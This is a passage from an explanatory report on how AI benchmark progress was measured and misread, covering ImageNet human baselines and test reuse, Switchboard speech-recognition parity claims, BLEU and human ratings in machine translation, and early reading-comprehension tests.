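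The best person was right 97.3% of the time and the best system 95.5%. The five people tested were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the systems of early 2015, when claims of superhuman accuracy began. On photographs of inanimate objects, the best person exceeded 99% and the best system reached 95%. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

Three of the five participants had reviewed the test labels before the experiment, but they then took a six-month break, and the highest scorer was not among those three. All five were unusually motivated. Their results are a better guide than the original 5.1% to what trained people can do, and they imply that machines caught up in about 2020 rather than 2015. The human baseline in speech recognition moved in a similar way.

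### Many attempts at one test

Researchers used the same ImageNet test photographs for years. Even when the labels are secret, a team that submits many versions of a system can keep whichever happens to score best. The organisers therefore allowed only two submissions a week.

ImageNet (2015) reported that a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu made at least 200 submissions from at least 30 accounts between November 2014 and May 2015, when the submission limit would have allowed about 48. During this period, *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reported a record top-5 error of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. The organisers said Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to submit again for 12 months. Wu apologised for what he called a mistake.

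The advantage was probably small but large enough to matter, because Baidu led Google by only 0.24 points. If 200 equally good and independent systems were tested on 100,000 photographs, the best result would be about 0.2 points lower than that system's true error rate through luck alone. Baidu's versions were similar to one another, so luck would have helped less. The team could also have used the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, and nobody can estimate that effect from the submissions.

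Constantin's chart of how image recognition scales with processing power also came from a Baidu paper, apparently this one. The breach doesn't undermine the chart, because Wu and colleagues measured training time using the public validation photographs. Their network reached 80% accuracy 24.7 times as fast with 32 graphics chips as with one. Constantin inferred that doubling the number of chips would raise accuracy less than proportionally, but this again depended on measuring accuracy rather than the logarithm of the error.

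A larger worry was that the whole field had gradually fitted its systems to one set of photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a new set of 10,000 photographs. They used the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the images under nearly the same instructions. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best system's top-1 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy from 96% to 90%, about the level of five years earlier.

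The ranking hardly changed. Across their systems, accuracy on the new photographs closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each extra point on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. If years of reuse had inflated the scores of later systems, those systems should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that the progress was real, though they could not rule out that reuse had inflated every system's score by the same amount.

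This result also looks different on a logarithmic scale. From AlexNet to the best system, top-1 error fell from 43.5% to 17.1% on the old photographs, and from 56.0% to 27.8% on the new ones. The improvement was slightly larger in points on the new test (28.2 against 26.4) but smaller as a ratio (2.0-fold against 2.5-fold). This is not necessarily a sign of overfitting, since harder photographs could have the same effect. Recht and colleagues sketched a simple model in which each system has a skill s, and the difficulty of the photographs follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

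accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Raising the average difficulty lowers every system's accuracy but leaves their ranking unchanged. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration rather than the true explanation.

They did have evidence that difficulty mattered. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its category. The average share was 73% in the main new set, close to the 71% for the original photographs. Top-1 accuracy was 12 points lower on the main set than on the original test, but 2 points higher on another new set with an average share of 93%. Every set contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet the researchers' method of choosing among them changed the scores by 14 points.

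Photographs with several valid labels account for another part of the drop, a substantial one according to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), which found more of them in the new set. But when Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid label, the systems still lost 5 to 8 points on the new photographs, while the five people lost less than one.

### ImageNet in 2026

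The ImageNet contest ended in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says it had essentially served its purpose as a benchmark by then. Researchers still use the data, however, and Volkov and colleagues call top-1 accuracy on the validation set the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. Most papers still use the labels from 2012.

General-purpose AI models score below specialised ones on this test. On the old labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.5% of the time, less than the 74.2% that Recht and colleagues measured for a version of VGG, a network design from 2014. The new labels raised GPT-5.4's score to 77.6% but barely changed EVA-02's, at 91.4%. GPT-5.4 can do far more than VGG, but it was not trained to reproduce ImageNet's categories and labelling habits. General models can also help check the labels. When GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, disagreed with the trained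 annotators on difficult photographs, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time.

The choice of photographs can also raise the share of wrong labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 of the categories but left out most wildlife, because wildlife photographs are so hard to label correctly. Researchers who want a harder test often select photographs that existing systems get wrong, which also selects photographs with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong, although part of that estimate relies on a single volunteer.

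## Speech recognition: a human line that moved

In speech recognition, the human baseline changed within months. In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its system transcribed telephone calls as accurately as professional transcribers. In March 2017, IBM published its own test of professionals, who were more accurate than those Microsoft had tested. Both companies used the same recordings, but IBM's transcribers worked under better conditions and took more care.

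### Word error rate

The usual metric is the word error rate. Scoring software lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript and counts the words that the system replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a caller says "she said it was in the car" and the system writes "she said was in a car now". The system has left out "it", replaced "the" with "a" and added "now". Three errors against a seven-word reference give a word error rate of 43%. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds many words.

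Every word has the same weight, so missing a "not" counts the same as missing a "the". Scoring also requires rules for whether "I'm" matches "I am" and how to treat "um". The usual rules come from NIST, the US standards agency, and don't penalise a system for leaving out an "um". Microsoft's system therefore deleted every "um" before scoring, according to *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017).

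### The Switchboard curve

Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations from the 1990s between strangers discussing an assigned topic. The benchmark uses about two hours of these calls, which NIST selected for an evaluation in 2000. They contain 21,400 words from 40 speakers. The same evaluation included CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

Casual conversation was much harder for machines to transcribe than speech read aloud. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996 the same technology had an error rate above 45% on Switchboard and below 5% on read speech. The table shows how the Switchboard error rate fell. The results up to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015), and the later ones from the companies' own papers.

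| Date | Word error rate | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | IBM |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University |
| 2004 | 15.2% | IBM |
| May 2015 | 8.0% | IBM |
| September 2016 | 6.2% | Microsoft |
| October 2016 | 5.8% | Microsoft |
| March 2017 | 5.5% | IBM |
| August 2017 | 5.1% | Microsoft |

Error rates stalled at around 15% in the mid-2000s. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues showed that deep neural networks were much better than the older statistical models at matching sounds to words. By 2015 several groups could easily reach 12–14% with systems simpler than the one IBM used in 2004. IBM and Microsoft then reduced errors further by training on about 2,000 hours of calls and combining several networks. Microsoft's networks had error rates of 6.4% to 7.7% individually and 5.8% together.

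Constantin called the 2011 change a discontinuity. The table probably exaggerates its size, because the last result before it, IBM's 15.2%, comes from a 2004 evaluation that used different calls. A single IBM network later had an error rate of 8.0% on the 2000 calls and 11.0% on the 2004 calls. The plateau at 15% was therefore partly due to harder calls.

### Two measurements of people

For years, researchers gave the human error rate as 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced this figure to a "personal communication" with no supporting data, and measured human performance themselves.

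Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of speech each week to a commercial transcription company. One week it added the NIST calls without telling the transcribers. One person typed each recording from scratch and another corrected the result. They heard the same short, separate segments that the machine processed, with only one side of the conversation. Microsoft then used trial and error to remove differences in spelling and format between the human transcripts and the reference, which improved the human score.

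*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes IBM's test. The transcription company Appen chose three transcribers for their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. The transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, and a senior transcriber then checked all their work. According to Stolcke and Droppo, they could also hear the whole conversation. The next table compares the error rates, using the February 2017 revision of Microsoft's paper.

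| Transcriber or system | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system, October 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's human figure of 5.1% is the score of the best of three transcribers, and IBM chose the best by their results on the test itself. The three averaged 5.3%, and IBM's system did slightly better than the first of them. The differences are also small. Microsoft's lead of 0.1 points over its transcribers amounts to about 21 words in the whole test, and Stolcke and Droppo found that it was not statistically significant. The 0.8 points between the two companies' human figures amount to about 170 words.

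By early 2017, machines had reached the range of professional transcribers on Switchboard but not on CallHome. All three of IBM's transcribers beat its system on CallHome by at least 2.5 points, and IBM called human parity on that test "a distant dream". Microsoft could claim parity on CallHome only because its own transcribers had done much worse than IBM's. IBM found that its best transcriber left out far fewer words than Microsoft's had, and Stolcke and Droppo suggested that hearing the whole conversation had helped.

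Microsoft matched IBM's human figure in August 2017 with the system in Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. The system improved partly by using the preceding conversation to predict the next words, context that Microsoft's own transcribers had lacked. By then Microsoft described human performance as a range that depends on the transcriber's effort. An earlier study of similar calls had found that careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1–4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. The journal version of the parity paper has a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and describes its 5.9% as an error rate for "commercial bulk transcription".

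The first AI Index report put its human line at 5.1%. This was the better choice for a chart of the best machines because it came from the more thorough measurement and the same calls as the machine scores. But it is closer to the error rate of a selected professional with plenty of time than to that of an ordinary listener.

The choice of human error rate also affects how accurate an earlier forecast looks. In May 2015 IBM extrapolated from past progress and predicted human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. Machines passed Microsoft's human figure after 17 months and matched IBM's after 27. But IBM had the old human figure of 4% in mind when it made the forecast. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported a record error rate of 4.3%, still short of that target, and said it was practically at the limit of the benchmark.

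### Too familiar a test

The AI Index also warned that systems might be overfitted to Switchboard, or adapted to this test more than to conversation in general. IBM had pointed out that 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training calls, some in as many as eight conversations, so a system could have learned their voices.

Stolcke and Droppo looked for this effect in Microsoft's results. Their system had an average error rate of 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. The human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, had nearly the same gap, with 6.0% and 7.7%, so the new speakers were probably just harder to understand. But four speakers are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the machine.

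Researchers had also tested their systems on the same calls for years, so IBM checked its progress on four other sets that had gone unused for more than a decade. A series of improvements to one network cut its errors by 10% on Switchboard and by 8–12% on the older sets. As with the new ImageNet photographs, the gains carried over to new material but the error rates were higher, at 9.6–10.7% on the older sets compared with 7.2% on Switchboard.

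### What the benchmark left out

In January 2017 Constantin wrote that machines were still far from human accuracy and gave Microsoft's 6.3% error rate as the best Switchboard result. That figure was already out of date. It apparently came from *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2016), whose current version gives 6.2%. Even 6.3% was close to the 5.9% Microsoft reported for humans. Constantin was therefore wrong about Switchboard, but right about CallHome, judging by IBM's later evidence, and about speech in everyday surroundings.

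Microsoft's own researchers also acknowledged problems with everyday speech. Xuedong Huang, a co-author of the parity paper, told Xconomy for *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans* (2016) that even the paper's system "performs badly" with several distant speakers, echoes and background noise. When Microsoft announced its 5.1% result, it listed noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

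Switchboard tests few of these conditions. Its callers are all native English speakers, each talking into a telephone on a separate channel. In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, Awni Hannun (2017) compared claims of human-level recognition to judging a self-driving car by one sunny day in a town without traffic. Two CallHome recordings show the difficulty with several speakers. In both, a second person joins in on the same side of the call, and Microsoft's system, which assumed one speaker per side, got 37.5% and 64.7% of the words wrong.

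The kind of mistake matters too. Most errors by people and machines involved the same short words, such as "I", "it" and "and". At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo asked attendees to tell human transcripts from machine ones by their mistakes. Attendees were right in 188 of 353 attempts, little better than chance. But on Switchboard the system wrote "uh-huh" for "uh" 29 times, and people did so four times. This error counts as one wrong word, but it could badly confuse a machine that has to hold a conversation, because a speaker says "uh" to keep talking and "uh-huh" to let the other person continue.

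In January 2017, Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of the year. He meant that machines would beat the average person, and compete with teams of people, on most recognised benchmarks, for example seven out of ten suggested by experts. A year later, he judged the forecast false because noise, accents and overlapping speakers still caused trouble and no leading laboratory claimed to have met his standard.

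Brundage's forecast was about benchmarks, but he judged it mainly by the broader ability, and he never asked experts to name the ten tests. If they had chosen mostly clean recordings, the result might have been closer. His verdict is still reasonable, since machines had not caught up with careful transcribers even on CallHome. He thought he had relied too much on one optimistic expert, and suggested that training on several hundred thousand hours of speech, instead of about 20,000, might have been enough.

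### Correcting the reference

By 2021, many of the remaining errors on Switchboard were in the reference transcripts or the scoring. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to check the transcripts against the recordings. Most corrections were to contractions, because NIST's software had expanded every "I'm" in the reference to "I am", whatever the caller had said. With a corrected reference and revised scoring rules, the error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell from 4.6% to 2.3%.

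Two paid transcription services that labelled the speakers scored 4.3% and 4.8% under the new rules. People often leave out stutters and other words that add little meaning, which raises their error rate. But the IBM system also did better when Faria and colleagues ignored omissions and measured only the share of transcribed words that were correct (98.1%, against 97.3% and 97.5%). The IBM system had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into separate utterances. Faria and colleagues also did not rescore the work of IBM's more careful transcribers of 2017, so the comparison does not cover them.

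Products lagged behind research systems. When Faria and colleagues tested Microsoft's commercial service on complete recordings in early 2022, its error rate was 8.6% with the original reference, well above the 5.1% of Microsoft's 2017 research system. With the corrected reference and scoring, the service's error rate was 4.5%, about the same as that of the human transcription services.

### Clean and everyday speech in 2026

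Researchers now test speech recognition on a wider range of recordings. As of March 2026, the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compared 86 systems on 12 datasets, on the grounds that no single dataset or metric is enough.

On broadcast speech, machines make few errors but can still make more than careful people do. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a machine error rate of 5.14% on about nine hours of US radio. When two people independently transcribed the same clips, they differed by 2.57%. Transcription conventions may explain part of the gap, and the human comparison covered only 100 of the 600 clips.

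Background voices cause far more errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems on audiobook sentences played in a room where several people were talking, with the microphone far from the source. Error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because the systems left words out. Some of the missing words were in clips that got no response at all. Google's Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of 100 clips and had an error rate of 40.3% on the others. People would miss words in such a room too, so these rates don't measure the gap between people and machines.

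*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) directly compared people with machines on speech degraded by radio compression and transmission errors. People did significantly better than Google's recogniser in every condition. A system based on OpenAI's Whisper beat people with one type of compression when the interruptions were short, but the gap between people and machines grew as the interruptions became longer.

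A recogniser can have a low word error rate on clean recordings and still miss many rare words, because common words dominate the average. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words in clearly read English but 32.9% of very rare ones. For about half of all the words it missed, at least one of two other recognisers got the word right from the same recording, so the sound of those words was probably clear enough. Errors on rare words matter because these include many of the names and technical terms that a reader most needs.

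## Machine translation: scores that cannot be compared across years

A sentence has many good translations, so software can't score a translation by counting wrong words, as it can with a transcript of a telephone recording. Researchers instead measure how closely the translation resembles professional ones. The usual metric, BLEU, is useful for comparing systems on the same test, but in 2017 Constantin and the AI Index both compared BLEU scores from different tests. Constantin saw no improvement between 2008 and 2012, and the AI Index's curve for English–German fell in its last year.

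### How BLEU works

BLEU, invented at IBM, rewards a machine translation for being close to professional human translations, called references (Papineni, 2002). The software splits the machine's text into words and punctuation marks and calculates the share that also appear in a reference. It then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Single-word matches mainly show that the content is right, and longer matches show that the text is fluent. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in a reference.

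If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, the score is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short output. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the phrases it was likely to get right. BP equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

Suppose the reference is "the minister said the new bridge will open in May". The table scores two possible translations.

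| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister said the new bridge opens in May | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| the minister said the old bridge will open in May | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.66 |

The first translation is correct and the second is wrong, but the second gets the higher score. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a test of hundreds or thousands of sentences, where many of these scoring errors cancel out. They usually multiply the score by 100, so 0.59 becomes 59 points.

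### What changes the score besides quality

If a second reference reads "the minister says the new bridge opens in May", the first translation's score rises from 59 to 100, because every sequence in it now matches one reference or the other. The effect is smaller in real tests but still large. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) reports that one system's English–Finnish translations scored 22.04 points with one reference and 25.25 with two. NIST's translation tests had four references, which helped push scores into the high 40s and made machines seem especially good at translating Arabic and Chinese.

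The score also depends on tokenisation, the rules for splitting text into words and punctuation. Splitting "rich-text" into two words, for example, changes which word sequences can match. When Post applied several common rules to the same translations, the scores differed by about one point on average and by 1.8 points for German–English. Ignoring capitalisation usually raised the score by up to about another point.

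Scores differ much more between language pairs. Under the contest's standard rules, the same online service scored 17.9 points from English into Latvian and 36.9 from Russian into English. The texts, the reference translations and the grammar of the target language were all different, so the gap doesn't show that its translations from Russian were twice as good.

Even the penalty for short output has changed. When there are several references, the penalty depends on which reference length is used for comparison. According to NIST (2009), its scoring program used the shortest reference in 2008 and, from 2009, the one closest in length to the output. NIST (2008) also reported results for a second version of BLEU that already used the closest length. One of IBM's Arabic systems scored 45.1 points on the official version and 42.8 on the second, while Google's entry in the same category lost only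 0.3 points.

### Arabic in 2008 and 2012

Constantin took the best Arabic–English scores from NIST's contests, about 0.48 in 2008 and 0.40 in 2012, and concluded that they showed no improvement in machine translation. The first figure is Google's 47.7 points. The second appears to be the 41.3 points of Canada's National Research Council (NRC) in NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012). Google did not enter in 2012, and its 2008 system was trained on more data than the main category's rules allowed.

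The texts were also very different. The 2008 test used Arabic news stories and web posts. For the 2012 test, translators put English reference translations from earlier tests into Arabic, Chinese, Dari, Farsi and Korean (NIST evaluation plan, 2012). This let NIST test five languages on the same content. The translators produced two versions of each text, one that kept close to the English and one that read as if originally written in the foreign language. NRC's system scored 41.3 points on the first version and 39.3 on the second.

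To allow comparisons across years, NIST set aside a separate "progress test". Entrants translated it, sent in the results and deleted every copy. The test stayed unseen between contests, and NIST reused it unchanged in 2008, 2009 and 2012, with four reference translations each time (NIST, 2013). NIST also rescored the 2008 entries with the later scoring program. The table shows the groups with results from both 2008 and 2012.

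| Source language and group | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, BBN | 41.9 | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Arabic, University of Le Mans | 41.1 | – | 46.4 |
| Arabic, University of Southern California | 40.3 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| Chinese, BBN | 30.6 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| Chinese, NRC | 24.8 | 28.1 | 33.7 |
| Chinese, University of Southern California | 29.9 | 32.3 | 31.9 |

All six entries improved between 2008 and 2012, and the Arabic systems gained 5 to 8 points. The 2008 entries from Southern California and BBN, an American research company, combined the output of several systems, which usually raises the score, so these two groups may have improved more than the table shows. The table covers only groups that entered in both years, so it can't show how much the best system in the world improved.

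BBN's results also show how misleading a change of test can be. In 2012, the same BBN system scored 49.5 points on the progress test and 40.9 on the retranslated texts that Constantin used. Comparing BBN's 2009 score on the progress test with its 2012 score on the retranslated texts would suggest a fall of about 3 points, although its score on the progress test rose by nearly 6.

Constantin's list contains a smaller mistake too. It gives 0.32 as the best Urdu score of 2008, but NIST's best Urdu score was 0.228, and 0.32 was the best score for Chinese.

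### The dip of 2017

The AI Index built its translation curve from the news task at WMT, a yearly contest that is now the Conference on Machine Translation. The organisers choose new articles every year so that no system can have seen them before. For each year, the AI Index plotted the best BLEU score on that year's articles for translation between English and German. It did not use a running maximum, so the curve could fall, and in 2017 the English–German line did. The AI Index said that real translation quality had probably not fallen.

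The lower scores in 2017 could plausibly come from the change in test articles. The new articles may have been harder, or their human translators may have followed the original wording less closely, which lowers the score of a literal but correct machine translation. Suppose a system scores 30 points on one year's articles and would score 25 on the next year's. If a better system wins the second contest with 28 points, the curve falls by two points even though translation has improved by three.

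If a change in the test articles can explain a fall of several points, it can also explain a rise of the same size. The long-term rise is better evidence of progress than any single year's change, but it still doesn't show how much of the gain came from better translation.

The BLEU curve also cannot show how close machines were to human translators, because no fixed BLEU score marks human quality. A professional who translates the same article will choose different words from the reference and score well below 100, so a system's distance from 100 does not measure its distance from human quality. A column on SupplyChainBrain, a trade website, nevertheless cited the AI Index for the claim that machines were getting close to translating news from German into English as well as people do.

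### Google's neural system

In September 2016, Google described a neural network meant to replace its phrase-based system, which assembled translations from short phrases found in human translations. Constantin thought it was unclear whether neural networks improved BLEU scores at all, but noted that people had rated Google's new translations "60-87% better". *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) contains evidence on both the BLEU scores and the human ratings.

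BLEU scores did improve. On the English–French test from the 2014 contest, the best phrase-based system scored 37.0 and a combination of eight Google networks scored 40.35. On English–German the scores were 20.7 and 26.2. The exact gains are uncertain because Post could not tell from the paper whether Google had ignored capital letters. Human ratings also favoured the neural system. People fluent in both languages rated 500 of the English–French translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The phrase-based system averaged 3.87, the neural system 4.46 and human translators 4.82.

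Google then trained the networks further to raise a score similar to BLEU. This added 0.81 BLEU points, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The sample may have been too small to detect a slight improvement, but after this result Google doubted whether the extra training improved anything except the metric, and left it out of its tests on material for the product.

The often-quoted percentages come from those product tests. The paper calls them relative improvements, and the ratings show how Google must have calculated them:

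relative improvement = (new system − old system) / (human − old system)

| Translation | Old system's rating | New system's gain | Human lead over old system | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 0.543 | 0.619 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 0.297 | 0.358 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 0.363 | 0.564 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 0.315 | 0.500 | 63% |
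| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 0.569 | 0.942 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 0.559 | 0.952 | 58% |

The percentages, which range from 60% to 87%, are the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. The ratings themselves rose by only 6–15%. Google described the result as a reduction of about 60% in translation errors, but nobody had counted errors. The percentage depends heavily on how far ahead the human translators were. The new system gained slightly more rating points translating English into Chinese than into Spanish, yet its percentage was much lower for Chinese.

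The raters saw single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. They were not always reliable, and one gave a perfect 6 to a French sentence that Google's researchers considered ungrammatical and wrong in meaning. But people can catch mistakes that barely affect BLEU. One English sentence said that recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors. The neural system wrote in fluent French that the events had attracted them, and the rater gave the translation a 2.

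### Scores copied from other papers

BLEU scores remained hard to compare after 2017, even when researchers used the same test. The English–German test from the 2014 WMT contest, for instance, exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers didn't report which they had used. Post released SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the test, applies the contest's tokenisation and prints all the settings on one line.

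Researchers were slow to adopt SacreBLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them and was the only measure of quality in 74.3%, although researchers had proposed at least 108 other metrics as improvements on it. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their scores with ones copied from earlier papers, often without checking that the two were comparable. In those two years, 17.4% of papers relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems trained or tested on different data.

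Marie and colleagues processed the same Chinese–English translations in different ways, which moved the score from 36.6 to 39.5. When they replaced the last sentence of a Japanese–English entry with one word repeated 10,000 times, its score fell from 25.5 to 18.7. In the 2020 contest, the Japanese–English system with the best BLEU score led by 1.1 points, a margin that many papers would have presented as clear progress. Human judges preferred the runner-up, which also scored higher on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of letters instead of words.

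A performance curve assembled from papers has all these problems. Since published improvements are often smaller than a point or two, some records on such a curve may reflect only a change in how researchers prepared the text.

### The claim of human parity

Human ratings avoid BLEU's faults but have others. In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored individual sentences from the 2017 contest, and the researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations.

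Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the same machine output with human translations. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. A sentence can look fine by itself but use the wrong pronoun, or call a company by a different name than the previous sentence did.

Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that part of the Chinese test material came from English articles that were translated into Chinese for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original Chinese and easier to translate back into English. Human translators still did better than the machine on articles originally written in Chinese. When rating translations, professional translators agreed with one another more than untrained raters did, and were better at telling human work from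 the machine's.

Microsoft had met its own definition of human parity, but the result applied only to isolated sentences, some of them unusually easy. As with speech recognition, the comparison with humans changed when the people involved had more context and skill.

### How to build a valid series

The simplest way to measure progress is to run new systems on an old test, as NIST did. This works only while the test stays secret. NIST gave its progress test to the entrants after the 2012 contest, so it could not use the test again. A public test may also end up in the text that later systems are trained on.

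Running old systems on new tests ensures that nobody tuned them to the test articles, which didn't exist when the systems were built. With the 2016 winner's score on the 2017 articles, the AI Index could have separated the change in translation quality from the change in test difficulty. But someone has to keep the old system working, and online services replace theirs without notice.

A third way is to have the same people rate a mix of old and new translations of the same texts, without knowing which is which. This avoids the problem with ratings from separate years, where one group of raters may give a 4 to a translation that another would give a 5. Showing the raters whole documents also gives them the context that was missing from Microsoft's test.

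WMT has moved towards this kind of rating within each year. Its 2025 contest offered 30 language pairs and compared 60 systems, including general-purpose language models that the organisers added themselves. Systems received whole documents, and for about half the language pairs professional annotators judged the results, mostly by marking the errors in each translation. The organisers selected texts that were hard to translate, because easy ones no longer separated the best systems. Harder texts make the ranking more informative, but they also mean that a lower average score than in earlier years would not show that translation had got worse.

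## Reading comprehension: the trend that 2017 readers got most wrong

Multiple-choice answers, unlike translations, are usually either right or wrong, so scores on a fixed set of questions are easier to compare across years. Constantin suggested, based mainly on three small tests with fixed answers, that deep learning might suit images and sound better than language. In October 2018, less than two years after the post, one neural network set records on eleven language tasks.

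### Three small tests

The scores came from a wiki run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The first test has 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each question gives a pair of words, such as mason and stone, and asks which of five other pairs has the same relationship (here, carpenter and wood).

Constantin described a roughly linear rise that ended with machines about level with the average college applicant. But the scores in ACL's *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)* do not rise after 2006. That year Peter Turney reported a method that got 56.1% right, and the best system of 2017 equalled it. The test has so few questions that this score has a margin of error of about five points either way. The six oldest methods listed date from 1995 to 2001, before the test existed, and Turney tested them all on it for a 2006 paper. None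 of the systems Constantin plotted used deep learning, so the curve could not show whether deep learning would have done better.

The human score of 57% was an estimate. In *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations*, Turney and Michael Littman calculated that the average college-bound student of 2002 would get 57% of all the SAT's verbal questions right, and assumed the analogies were as hard as the rest. When Christoph Lofi later gave the analogies to groups of people and combined their votes, the groups scored 81.5%.

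The second test gives a system a question and a set of sentences, and the system ranks the sentences by how likely they are to contain the answer. At each correct sentence in the ranking, the scorer calculates what share of the sentences up to and including that one are correct, then averages these shares. If the correct sentences are ranked first and fourth, the score is (1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75.

In ACL's *Question Answering (State of the art)*, the best average score rises from 0.603 in 2007 to 0.709 in 2013. The first neural network scored 0.711 in 2014, so Constantin was right that it brought no jump. The best score then reached 0.780 in 2016. Scores rose by 0.018 a year from 2007 to 2013 and by 0.024 a year from 2013 to 2016, but 100 test questions are too few to tell these rates apart. Some researchers also used a cleaned version of the test with 68 questions, on which the 2016 system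 scored 0.801.

In the third test, a system must decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. It is graded by an F score, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that are right with the share of real paraphrases it finds. According to ACL's *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, 66.5% of the 1,725 test pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "yes" would get an F score of 79.9%. The record was 85.9%, set in 2013 using matrix factorisation, and the neural networks of 2015 and 2016 scored 84.7–85.3%. Constantin's curve therefore covered a narrow range, and most of the methods on it were only a few points better than a constant "yes".

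These tests were poor evidence about what deep learning could do with language. Few people had tried deep learning on them, and the paraphrase test had only 4,076 training pairs, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs.

### The sensory-data conjecture

Constantin suggested a reason for the apparent difference between language and perception. Convolutional networks, the type then used for images, seemed to resemble the brain's sensory cortex, so one would expect them to do well with sights and sounds. People might also have abilities beyond pattern recognition that let them work with concepts, symbols and principles.

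In videos of DeepMind's agent playing the Atari game Breakout, the agent discovered the best strategy, tunneling through the bricks and bouncing the ball around behind them. But it moved its paddle in jerks instead of waiting where the ball was going to land, as a player who understood the law of reflection would. Constantin called this creative learning without conceptual learning.

The post called the idea speculative and limited the doubt to the algorithms of the day. It noted that the rival approach, writing rules by hand, had failed badly enough to cause several slumps in AI research. It also described the question of whether deep learning could ever be general as perhaps theoretical.

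### SQuAD and the human score

In June 2016, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had already published a much larger language benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), with 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Online workers wrote the questions and highlighted the answer to each one in the paragraph. About 80% of the articles were for training, and 10% were for a hidden test.

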